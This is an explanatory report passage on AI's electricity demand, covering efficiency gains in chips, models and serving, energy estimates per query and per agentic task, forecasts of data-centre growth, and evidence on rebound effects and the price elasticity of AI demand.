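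Luccioni and colleagues call for full disclosure, policies that penalise unsustainable practices, and business models that do not depend on perpetual growth, but they do not propose a fixed cap. They note that proposals to limit the scale of AI or tax data centres' carbon remain marginal in the field. In May 2026, Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly head of AI sustainability at Salesforce, launched the Sustainable AI Group to help organisations make measurable decisions about sustainable AI (Goldman, 2026, *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*).

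There is still little research on AI's effects across the whole economy. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects and found that 82% reported mainly positive ones. Only 11% looked at system-wide effects such as rebound. Most of the others examined particular applications, many of them designed to help the environment, so the 82% figure is weak evidence about AI's total effect. But even among the system-wide studies, 53% were positive. Reinvestment clearly happens, but it is not yet known how much of the savings it uses up.

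### Which uses should come first

If clean power is scarce and demand for it will not stop growing by itself, some people and companies will not get the power they want. Supporters of digital sufficiency, an approach that aims to lower computing's total use of energy and materials, think those with the least valuable uses should go without.

The ranking can apply to whole sectors or to uses of AI. The Green Screen Coalition wants schools, hospitals and households to have priority access to energy, along with electric heating and transport when energy is scarce. It also asks governments to place caps or moratoria on data centres' energy demand. Wiesner and colleagues rank uses of AI, and would allow intensive reasoning models for cancer research, climate modelling and renewable energy but restrict them for holiday planning, personalised advertising and entertainment. Luccioni and colleagues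 suggest that, under a limited energy budget, governments might encourage uses that serve the United Nations' development goals or national security ahead of personalised advertisements.

Some uses of AI also cause harm unrelated to their electricity use. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, point to fossil fuel extraction, deep-sea mining and targeted advertising, and cite an industry analysis in which AI and other digital tools cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10 to 20%. An expert interviewed by Schön and colleagues described how India's state oil company used AI to choose three drilling sites, all of which proved productive. Running that model may have taken very little power, and a ranking of AI uses based only on energy per task would leave out the model's main effect on the climate.

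Critics reply that no one can rank uses fairly because people disagree about what is valuable. One person may rely for company on a film that another calls trivial. The same model on the same chips answers questions about tumours and hotels, so a regulator would need to know what people were asking, which would seriously invade their privacy. Companies would also have a strong incentive to describe their work as research. The ranking might also save little electricity. A demanding agentic task at 50 Wh uses as much as about 170 ordinary text questions, so a scientist's agent could easily use more than many people planning holidays.

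These objections are strong against ranking individual requests but weaker against ranking sectors. Electricity planners already treat hospitals differently from other customers when power runs short. A market also ranks uses, by putting first whoever can pay most. Advertising is very profitable, while a household choosing between a gas boiler and a heat pump may have little to spend. The same problem affects Wiesner and colleagues' suggestion that high enough taxes would leave only those energy-intensive uses that bring matching social value. A tax removes uses that people will not pay for, and some of those could be more valuable to society than the ones that remain.

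Luccioni and colleagues quote a separate objection from Castro, who sees no more reason to worry about energy for AI than about energy for television, microwaved popcorn or lights. They answer that AI already causes significant harm, that societies can judge some uses necessary and others unnecessary, and that AI could transform the economy in a way most other uses of energy could not. The first two points also apply to television. A better reason for treating data centres separately is that their demand is new, fast-growing and concentrated, so a decision about one site can affect a whole regional grid.

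Someone who accepts this might still prefer a single carbon price for all users, since it would cut emissions without anyone having to judge the value of AI. Kunkel and colleagues think carbon prices have been too low to change how companies use AI, and that providers could avoid them by moving to other regions. They also doubt that companies will voluntarily limit their prompts, since each one has almost no effect. Their objections to carbon pricing depend on whether governments will set an adequate price and enforce it, and a cap on data centres would face some of the same political resistance.

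Gujral and colleagues would require developers to show that a new data centre reduces the total burden on the environment, rather than moving it elsewhere or postponing it. Schön and colleagues similarly propose a test that weighs social benefits against environmental harms before a company releases a model or builds major infrastructure. Applied strictly, the first test would also stop a new hospital, which adds to electricity use, unless planners made an exception for its value to society, so it cannot replace a ranking of uses. Both tests also require deciding whether it is worse to impose an unnecessary limit, which could delay useful research and services, or to allow unnecessary growth, which could leave behind gas plants that run for decades.

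## How fast AI is becoming more efficient, and how far that can go

If efficiency improved fast enough, AI's electricity use could level off without a cap on data centres. A tenfold yearly fall in energy per task might be enough if it lasted, but that figure combines improvements that happen at very different rates. Chips improve slowly and steadily. Models and the software that runs them have improved much faster, partly through steps that operators can take only once. The best data-centre buildings can hardly become more efficient.

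### Chips

Engineers measure a chip's efficiency in calculations per joule (3,600 joules make one watt-hour). According to the IEA, leading AI chips have become 30 to 40% more efficient each year over the past decade, though progress is uneven and gradually slowing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the upper figure in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The IEA drew on Epoch AI's data, so the two sources amount to one estimate. At 40% a year, chips would do 5.4 times as much work per joule after five years, and at 30%, 3.7 times.

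Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs use about 40% of the electricity in AI data centres. The rest goes to ordinary processors, memory, networking, power conversion and cooling. If GPUs needed half as much electricity for the same work and nothing else changed, the site would use 20% less electricity.

Computers use far more energy moving data than doing arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one 16-bit calculation and about 5 picojoules for reading a single bit from main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as calculating with it. Many of the largest savings come from fetching fewer numbers or using each one more often after it is fetched.

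### Models

Developers have also found ways to get the same performance from fewer calculations. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 2.8 times a year. The IEA still uses that estimate, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also takes its rate of progress from a 2024 study.

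Later work suggests this rate is not steady. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. The gains also depend on the size of the training run. The usual estimate is 22,000-fold over ten years, but the gain may be only 20-fold for very small runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which looks for later models that match earlier ones with less computing, had too little data to test that dependence. If progress comes in rare jumps, the average over the past decade is a weak basis for predicting the next five years.

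These estimates concern training. For everyday use, the main gain has come from getting similar answers from smaller models. In distillation, developers train a small model on a large one's answers. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that this has cut energy use five- to tenfold. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its parameters for each piece of text. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Costs also include hardware and profit margins, so they are only a loose guide to energy.

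### Serving many users at once

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decoding). For each new token, the chip has to load the parameters it needs from memory, no matter how many users are waiting.

Batching reduces the energy used per token because the chip loads the parameters once and uses them to write the next token for many users together. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the effect on a server with two recent Nvidia GPUs. When requests rose from one to 16 a second, output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second, while the server's power draw rose only from 1,185 to 1,375 W. Energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2, from about 2.96 to 0.92 joules.

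Caching avoids repeated work. As a model generates text, it stores interim results for every earlier token in a key-value cache. Prefix caching reuses those results when a new request begins with the same text as an old one. This suits agents, which resend a long and growing record of the job at every step.

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, so the chip moves and multiplies less data. *Position* (2026), a paper on energy per token, gathers separate experiments on models of about 65 billion parameters, in which going from 16 bits per number to 4 cut the energy per token from roughly 3.5 joules to 1.2. Answers can get worse if developers remove too much precision.

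In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once, keeping those before the first mistake. This reduces the number of steps the large model takes and can double or triple output speed.

These savings overlap, so their factors do not simply multiply. An operator also cannot keep repeating them, because once its batches are full and its models run on 4-bit numbers, it has to look elsewhere for the next tenfold gain.

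### What a text question uses

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports energy measurements from the machines that serve Google's Gemini assistant. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh, of which the accelerators used 0.14 Wh, their host processors and memory 0.06, idle machines kept ready for surges 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02. These figures exclude training, outside networks and users' own devices. When the researchers counted only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres, they got 0.10 Wh. Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from such choices about which equipment and data centres to count.

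Google's median can also understate average energy use, because long, demanding prompts barely affect a median but add to total electricity use. Google ranked its models by their average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. Oviedo and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, estimate that the median question uses 0.31 Wh, but that a billion such questions a day would use 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh each. Long answers raise the average, and spare machines and networking add another 31%.

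The same caution applies to Google's finding that energy use for the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to fuller use of machines. If Google moved ordinary prompts to a smaller model, the median would drop steeply even if the heaviest prompts used as much energy as before. The typical prompt does use less energy, but the 33-fold figure cannot be applied to Gemini as a whole.

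OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query comes from a June 2025 blog post by Sam Altman. Elsworth and colleagues point out that he did not explain the method or what the figure covers.

Oviedo and colleagues worked from the outside, with published benchmarks for open models. Their method is:

energy per query = PUE × server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second

If a server with eight GPUs draws 7.1 kW, the PUE is 1.2, and the server generates 2,300 tokens a second across all users, each token takes about 3.7 joules. A 300-token answer then takes 1,110 joules, or 0.31 Wh. The researchers sampled 10,000 combinations of answer length, power and PUE for models above 200 billion parameters, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They estimated 0.39 Wh for the largest Llama model, while two independent measurements, which mostly counted only the GPUs, gave 0.21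 Wh.

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Published estimates for a short question on a well-run system thus differ by at most a factor of three. Older estimates of around 3 Wh assumed that servers handled one request at a time.

### Reasoning and agents

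Long answers use much more energy. In the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, a reasoning query with a median of 5,000 output tokens used 3.91 Wh, about 13 times as much as the ordinary query. This estimate is probably too low, because they assumed that servers maintain their speed on very long answers.

Reasoning uses more energy mainly because the model writes more. Luo and colleagues found that turning on a model's reasoning mode made it write 75% more tokens on competition mathematics and 21% more on easier problems, while energy per token changed by less than 1%. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) found in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, but energy rises faster. Accuracy per joule peaked at an intermediate length and was up to 3.1 times lower at the extremes of a fourfold range of lengths.

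The IEA's estimate of 50 Wh for an agentic task with reasoning assumes four to six model calls in a row and counts only the GPUs' energy use. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* uses the same chart to put an agentic task without reasoning at about 1.1 Wh. The underlying benchmark runs one request at a time, without batching, so that models can be compared fairly. Oviedo and colleagues found that measuring without batching overstates the energy use of ordinary queries 4- to 20-fold. If the same held for agents, the task with reasoning would take between 2.5 and 12.5 Wh in a busy data centre.

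But many agents make far more than six calls. Luo and colleagues gave an agent 50 software-repair tasks from a standard benchmark and measured the whole server's energy use. Each task used 2,989 kilojoules on average, or about 830 Wh. At the server's average draw of 1,406 W, that is about 35 minutes of work. The GPUs accounted for only 56% of the power. They were almost idle whenever the agent ran a command or a test, while the CPUs kept working.

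The model was modest, with 27 billion parameters, but the server ran only one agent. The researchers' figures imply about 51,000 output tokens per task, which would need only about 13 Wh at the 0.92 joules per token that the same server reached at full load. A real agent would use more, because this estimate leaves out running tools and reading the long record at each step. Commercial services should use between 13 and 830 Wh for this kind of work, a range too wide to be much use for forecasting.

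Longer prompts are a large part of the problem. According to Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, the median prompt has grown from roughly 1,000 tokens to 68,000 in agentic work. They calculate that one such request uses 13 times the GPU energy of an ordinary one. Prefix caching removes 93% of the energy used to process the prompt, but the request still uses 4.8 times as much as an ordinary one because the model has to read the whole stored record for every token it generates. An agent may send dozens of these requests to finish one job.

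| Source | Unit of work | What the figure covers | Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | Servers, idle machines, cooling | 0.24 |
| OpenAI | Average ChatGPT query, June 2025 | Not stated | 0.34 |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Answer of about 300 tokens | Server and cooling, simulated | 0.31 |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Answer of about 5,000 tokens | Server and cooling, simulated | 3.91 |
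| Ostrovsky | 100-word message to a free chatbot | Includes a share of development | 0.6 |
| IEA | Agentic task with reasoning, 4 to 6 calls | GPUs only, no batching | 50 |
| Luo and colleagues | Software-repair task, one at a time | Whole server, without the building's cooling | 830 |

*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the research, calls the energy use of agents largely unexplored and suggests counting energy per successful task. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, also wants energy reported per completed task, including retries and calls to other software. An agent that uses half the energy per attempt but fails two times in three would save nothing. Artificial Analysis, which tests hardware, now rates systems by how many coding agents they can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed.

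### What the new capacity is for

The ten billion daily questions in the IEA's example would use 10 GWh a day. AI-focused data centres used roughly 155 TWh in 2025, or 425 GWh a day, so the questions would be a little over 2% of that.

Counting chips gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the AI chips in place at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model, depending on how much text each request contains. Ten billion 300-token answers a day would require 35 million tokens a second, which is 7% of the lowest estimate, for very long prompts, and under 1% of the highest.

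Agents explain part of the rest. *AgentX InferenceXv3* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, multi-step agentic jobs now dominate the traffic on commercial AI servers, and that business spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026. Token counts have grown accordingly. *Position* cites a Chinese figure of about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, around a thousand times the level of early 2024 and nearly fifty times what ten billion short answers would need. But such counts may include text that models process as input, which takes much less energy per token than text they generate.

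To use half of AI's electricity in 2025, agents would have had to complete more than four billion tasks a day at 50 Wh each, or four for each of a billion people. At 830 Wh each, they would have had to complete about 250 million a day, still a great many for a technology that was just coming into wide use. Agents are a better explanation for the capacity now on order than for the electricity already used.

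Research and development probably used much of the 2025 total. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites press reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went neither to serving users nor to the training runs behind its released models. Ostrovsky found that final training runs took less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, abandoned models and practice data.

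Video generation and the AI used in search engines, recommendations and advertising add to the total. The IEA says generating a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text answer. At 300 Wh each, 100 million videos a day would use 30 GWh, three times as much as the ten billion questions.

### Computing power against efficiency

Chip sales give an estimate of how fast AI's power demand is growing, even without data on what the chips do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If computing per watt improves 1.4-fold a year, the power draw of newly sold chips grows about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4), or 1.9-fold if efficiency improves by only 30% a year. After five years at the lower rate, new chips would draw about 18 times as much power as this year's.

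Yet the IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres only to triple by 2030, or grow about 25% a year. One reason is that its model counts the servers that manufacturers expect to ship, and factories cannot grow at Epoch AI's pace for long. Analysts cited by the IEA think the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. A new chip factory takes about two years to start operating.

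If manufacturers shipped 10 GW of AI servers in 2025, growth of 1.8 times a year would bring shipments to 18 GW in 2026, 32 GW in 2027 and about 180 GW in 2030. The 2027 figure is already above the memory limit. The IEA expects shipments of about 20 GW a year by 2030, and it expects the number of accelerators shipped to rise 2.2-fold over the five years.

The other reason is that each year's sales add to the machines already in use. At the average load that the IEA assumes for all data centres, 155 TWh corresponds to about 37 GW of capacity and 465 TWh to about 110 GW. To close that gap, operators would have to add around 15 GW a year, net of retirements. Electricity use can therefore triple even if shipments grow slowly.

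On the IEA's path, power shipments double in five years, so sales of computing power would grow only about 1.6-fold a year. Growth has slowed before, from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. But at one big chip supplier, Broadcom, the computing power of Google TPUs shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's latest figures.

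Ostrovsky calculates that if current trends last to the end of the decade, AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 GW, nearly as much as the IEA's path implies for the whole world. For the next two years, the memory limit makes the IEA's figures more believable than the trend. After that, their accuracy depends on how quickly factories and grids expand, and the 7% gap between the IEA's central and high cases for 2030 looks too narrow.

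The 40% figure may also understate the gains from new chips for agents, whose long records make memory and the links between chips more important than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If power grew about 1.9-fold, capacity for agents per watt rose about 2.5-fold. Each gigawatt therefore serves more agents, but total power use does not fall while companies buy as many gigawatts as they can connect.

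### How far efficiency can go

The building is the layer closest to its efficiency limit. Lowering an old server room's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 saves a quarter of its electricity, but going from 1.1 to the minimum of 1.0 would save only 9%, and Google's fleet is already at 1.09. Operators have to make most design choices, such as liquid cooling or a cool location, before construction, so less efficient sites will remain in use for years.

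Oviedo and colleagues estimate that improvements across the whole system, already in use somewhere or close to it, could cut energy per query 8- to 20-fold. Their cautious estimate multiplies gains of 1.5 from hardware and buildings, 2 from serving and 2.5 from models. Their optimistic estimate multiplies gains of 2, 2.5 and 4. If energy per task kept falling tenfold every year, these savings would be used up in about a year. The fall would then slow unless researchers kept finding new savings at an extraordinary rate. Operators have already made some of these savings since 2025, for instance by sending easy questions to small models.

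Chips could still become much more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated the efficiency limit for CMOS, the technology in nearly all present processors. They added the energy needed to switch the transistors in one calculation to the energy needed to charge the wires between them, using the lowest values they thought achievable. Their central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach that limit about 16 years after the H100's launch, in the late 2030s.

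One standard deviation either way puts the ceiling between about 40 and about 1,000 times the H100's energy efficiency, and the date chips would reach it between the early 2030s and the early 2040s. The ceiling applies only to arithmetic, not to the whole data centre. Factories and grids matter much more than physics for projections to 2030, but there is a serious possibility that chips will stop improving by 2040.

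Landauer's principle sets a more fundamental limit. Erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The H100 uses roughly 250 million times as much energy for each 16-bit calculation. But each calculation involves many bits, and Ho and colleagues think that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum, so chips could never close most of that gap.

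New hardware could improve efficiency by more than the yearly 30 to 40%, mainly by using less energy to move data. Manufacturers can stack memory directly on top of the processor, which shortens the distance data travels but concentrates heat and makes the chip harder to build. They can also replace electrical links with optical ones. According to the IEA, optical links between racks are entering production now, and links between chips should follow from about 2027 or 2028. Oviedo and colleagues report that chips built only for inference can already produce 5 to 20 times as many tokens per watt, but they are less useful for anything else.

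More radical designs could exceed this ceiling. Analogue chips calculate with continuous voltages, and other chips do the arithmetic inside the memory. Reversible computing avoids erasing information, so Landauer's bound does not apply to it. Ho and colleagues left all of these out of their estimate. They note that even partly reversible computing would require substantial changes to chip design, because signals would have to arrive in step across the whole circuit.

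## Whether cheaper AI leads to more energy use

Most improvements in AI's efficiency also make AI cheaper, and people generally use more of something when its price falls. Wiesner and colleagues think companies would probably reinvest the savings even if hardware became another 10 times as efficient and software 1,000 times, whereas Koomey and Masanet attribute AI's growth to the spread of a new technology. If efficiency drives the growth, further gains will not reduce electricity use, but if the growth has other causes, AI would be using far more electricity without the gains already made.

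### Jevons and the rebound effect

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question*, about how long Britain's cheap coal would last. He argued that better steam engines would increase coal use, though many people hoped they would reduce it. James Watt's engine did the same work as earlier engines with much less coal. That made steam power affordable for businesses that had done without it, and coal use rose.

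Economists use the term rebound effect for the part of an expected saving that gets lost in this way. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, gives the usual formula:

rebound = (1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving) × 100%

If a company doubles the efficiency of its models, it might expect to use 50% less electricity but save only 30% because cheaper AI attracts more use. The rebound is the share of the expected saving lost to that extra use, in this case 1 − 30/50, or 40%. At a rebound of 100%, the company would save nothing. Above 100%, it would use more electricity than it would have without the improvement, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox.

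The rebound is measured against a world in which the efficiency improvement never happened, not against last year's use. If demand is growing fast for other reasons, AI's electricity use can rise every year even when the rebound is zero.

Direct rebound is extra use of the service that became cheaper, such as more questions to a chatbot. Indirect rebound is extra energy use elsewhere. For example, a firm that saves money on AI may spend it on flights, and a factory that uses AI to cut costs may produce more goods. The extra deliveries and factory output in He and colleagues' estimate for the United States are indirect rebound. Economy-wide rebound is the sum of the two.

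### When total energy rises

The size of the direct rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Assume that computing is the whole cost of a task, that operators pass all savings on to customers, and that the elasticity (ε) is the same at every price. If an improvement multiplies the computing needed per task by k, it multiplies both the energy and the price per task by k. The number of tasks then changes by a factor of k^(−ε), so:

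change in total energy = k × k^(−ε) = k^(1−ε)

For a halving of computing per task, k is 0.5:

| Price elasticity | Number of tasks | Energy per task | Total energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.5 | × 0.71 | 41% |
| 1 | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 0.5 | × 1.41 | 183% |

Total energy therefore rises only if the elasticity is above 1. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) state in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the elasticity is above 1 if total spending rises when the price falls. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that AI meets this condition because each tenfold cut in cost expands the market more than tenfold.

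Real markets depart from these assumptions. Computing is rarely a customer's whole cost, since someone has to set up the task and check the answer. Halving the price of computing therefore cuts the cost of the finished job by less than half. People with a flat monthly subscription pay nothing extra for one more question, so they benefit from efficiency through looser usage limits rather than a lower price.

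Prices can also fall by much more than costs. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest version of that model, by about 80%, and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes rewritten low-level code that helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. It adds that the new prices make high-volume work economical at much greater scale, so the company evidently expects customers to use the models more. But a 20% saving is too small to explain an 80% price cut, and Axios also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. A price cut that a company funds from its profits acts as a subsidy. It does not reduce the energy used per task, so all the extra use adds to electricity demand.

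### Savings in electricity alone

Some improvements save only electricity. Better cooling is the clearest example, because the operator still needs just as many chips. These improvements have little effect on the price of AI, since electricity is a small part of its cost.

*Photons = Tokens* gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 Wh per output token, depending on the size of the model, and uses 0.0005 Wh in its calculations. At that rate, a million tokens would take 0.5 kWh, which costs 4 cents at an assumed 8 cents per kWh. Luna's new price is $1.20 per million output tokens, so electricity makes up about 3% of the price. Electricity is a larger share of the cost of serving the model, because the price also has to cover research and profit, but that share is probably still below 10%.

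If electricity is 5% of the cost of a task, halving the energy per task lowers the cost by 2.5%. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers would ask for about 4% more tasks, and total energy use would fall to 52% of its earlier level, a rebound of 4%. In general, a small saving in electricity alone raises total energy use only if the elasticity is greater than 1 divided by electricity's share of the cost. For a 5% share, the elasticity would have to be above 20, far higher than any estimate for AI.

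Most of the recent gains in AI, however, came from smaller models, batching and lower-precision numbers, which let each chip do more work. These changes cut chip and electricity costs together, so the relevant threshold is close to 1.

The rule about electricity savings does not hold for an operator that cannot get more power. Suppose a site has filled its 100 MW grid connection and has customers waiting. If better cooling frees 5 MW, the operator will install more servers to use it. The site still draws 100 MW, a rebound of 100%, even though electricity is a small part of its budget. On the figures above, a freed kilowatt-hour can generate two million tokens, which would sell for $2.40 at Luna's price. That is 30 times what the electricity costs, though the operator also has to buy chips.

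The grid connection keeps the rebound at that site from exceeding 100%. But a site that earns more per megawatt is more attractive to build, so over several years the same improvement could lead to more sites. A chip shortage has a similar effect to the grid limit, because while customers are waiting, software that serves each request faster leaves the chips as busy as before.

### Rebound in whole economies

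Economists have studied rebound mostly for energy in general, across whole countries. They use two main methods. Simulations describe an economy as a set of linked equations, raise energy efficiency by a few percent, and compare the result with a version in which nothing changed. Statistical studies look for the effect in past data. Santetti reviews both, and his survey includes these results:

| Economy | Method | Rebound |
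|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Simulation, 5% gain in all 25 sectors | 30% at first, 50% after about 25 years |
| Scotland, commercial transport | Simulation, 5% gain | 37% at first, 38% later |
| Spain | Simulation, 5% gain | 87% in the long run |
| Austria, households | Simulation, 10% gain in fossil fuel use | 65% |
| United States and United Kingdom, 1980–2010 | Statistical | 13% |
| China, 1980–2010 | Statistical | Over 100% |
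| United States, 1973–2016 | Statistical | 100% after four years |
| United States and four European countries | Statistical | 78 to 101% |

In the British case, a 5% improvement in efficiency reduced energy use by 3.5% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. Santetti also estimates the rebound for the United States, using a model that lets the relationships between energy use, economic activity and energy prices change over time. He finds that it is close to 100%, with the savings gone within about three years. In the 1990s, energy use even rose on balance.

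Rebound estimates for the United States alone range from 13% to slightly over 100%, so the method matters at least as much as the country. Simulation results depend heavily on the assumed elasticities. Several of the statistical studies, including Santetti's, treat any fall in energy use that prices and economic activity do not explain as an efficiency gain. A mild winter could therefore be counted as an efficiency gain, and the return to normal the following year would then look like rebound.

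AI's direct rebound could well be larger than that of heating and transport, where many needs are already met, because people are still discovering uses for AI. In the Austrian study, direct effects were only 8 to 12%, and indirect effects made up the rest of the 65% rebound. If AI is similar, studies of how much people use AI will miss most of the rebound.

### How buyers respond to the price of AI

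The best public evidence on AI prices comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can buy access to hundreds of models and switch between them by changing one line of code. Demirer and colleagues used its records to compare companies that sell the same open model at different prices. Because the model is identical, differences in its quality cannot explain why one seller attracts more use. With 32,539 daily observations, they estimated the elasticity in three ways:

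| What the estimate holds constant | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 |
| The model on each date, and each seller's lasting qualities | 1.11 |

The lowest figure understates the response to price because better models both cost more and attract more users. The other two are just above 1, and the uncertainty around the 1.11 extends well below 1. They also measure something narrower than the demand for AI. If ten companies sell the same model and one cuts its price by 10%, it may gain 11% more use entirely at the expense of the other nine. That seller's elasticity would be about 1.1, but total use would not change. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the market-wide elasticity is substantially smaller, and that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. Some of the measured response may not come from customers, because OpenRouter's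 software automatically sends many requests to cheaper sellers.

The study relies on day-to-day price changes, so it cannot measure the long-run effect of lower prices. A firm may need a year or more to decide what to do with cheaper AI and build a product on it. Jevons was also writing about change over decades.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compared different models on the same marketplace, allowing for each one's ability, speed and other features. They found an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model. They doubt this figure because a seller facing an elasticity below 1 could raise its price, lose few customers and earn more, so profitable companies should not be in that position. If expensive models have advantages that the data do not record, the true response to price is stronger than 0.7. This estimate, too, mostly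 reflects switching between models.

*State of AI* (2026) concludes from OpenRouter's records that demand is inelastic overall, but it reports some signs of the Jevons paradox among very cheap, fast models, which people began to use for far more tasks. Businesses with critical work kept paying high prices, while hobbyists and automated software pipelines moved to cheap models.

A sale from 27 July to 14 August 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenAI's Terra and Luna models were discounted on OpenRouter, while the larger Sol model stayed at its list price. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, price cuts of up to 60% raised daily use of Terra 5.6-fold, and cuts of up to 90% raised use of Luna 13.8-fold. Use of Sol rose only 1.1-fold. These figures imply elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

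These are again elasticities for single models. OpenRouter reports that about three quarters of Terra and Luna's gain in market share came from other companies. But shares always add up to 100%, so rivals would have lost share even if customers had used the discounted models only for new work. The two models rose from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on the marketplace, so the sale increased total use by no more than about 8%, even if none of that use replaced other models. In the six days after the sale ended, daily use of the two models was 38% higher than during it, despite the higher prices, so customers were evidently still adopting them for reasons besides price.

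### The DeepSeek episode

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its V3 and R1 models, which it sold at roughly a tenth of its competitors' prices. Investors reasoned that if good AI needed far less computing, companies would buy fewer chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost $589 billion in market value in a day, according to Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*. Others predicted that cheaper AI would increase the demand for chips, as Jevons would have expected.

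Demand did increase in 2025, and Wing, an investment firm, calls the episode the cleanest natural experiment on the question. The increase shows that one large gain in efficiency need not shrink the industry. It is much weaker evidence that the gain caused the growth, because companies were already building data centres, and reasoning models and agents arrived in the same year.

Zhang and colleagues found that the DeepSeek launch could not serve as a price experiment. Competitors' list prices barely moved in the eight weeks around it, so most customers paid what they had paid before. When the researchers applied the same statistical method to every other eight-week period in their data, they got similar results, and the DeepSeek period was in the middle of the range.

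Low prices did not give open models like DeepSeek's a lasting gain in market share. Demirer and colleagues found that such models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December.

### Growth in use and its other causes

AI use has grown sharply while prices have fallen. Between early January and mid-November 2026, OpenRouter customers' paid token use rose 44-fold and their spending 7.6-fold, while the average price per token fell by 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) describes a similar pattern among business customers of the payments company Ramp, whose token use rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold.

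Spending rose as prices fell, which would imply an elasticity above 1 if nothing else had changed, but much else did. In the OpenRouter figures, the elasticity that EconoTimes reports fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. Customers' sensitivity to price is unlikely to fall by three quarters in half a year, so the measure must also reflect new products and new customers. In the latest four weeks, token use rose by 39% while spending stayed flat, which on its own would imply an elasticity of 1. Part of the fall in price may also come from agents' repeated prompts, which sellers bill at a deep discount.

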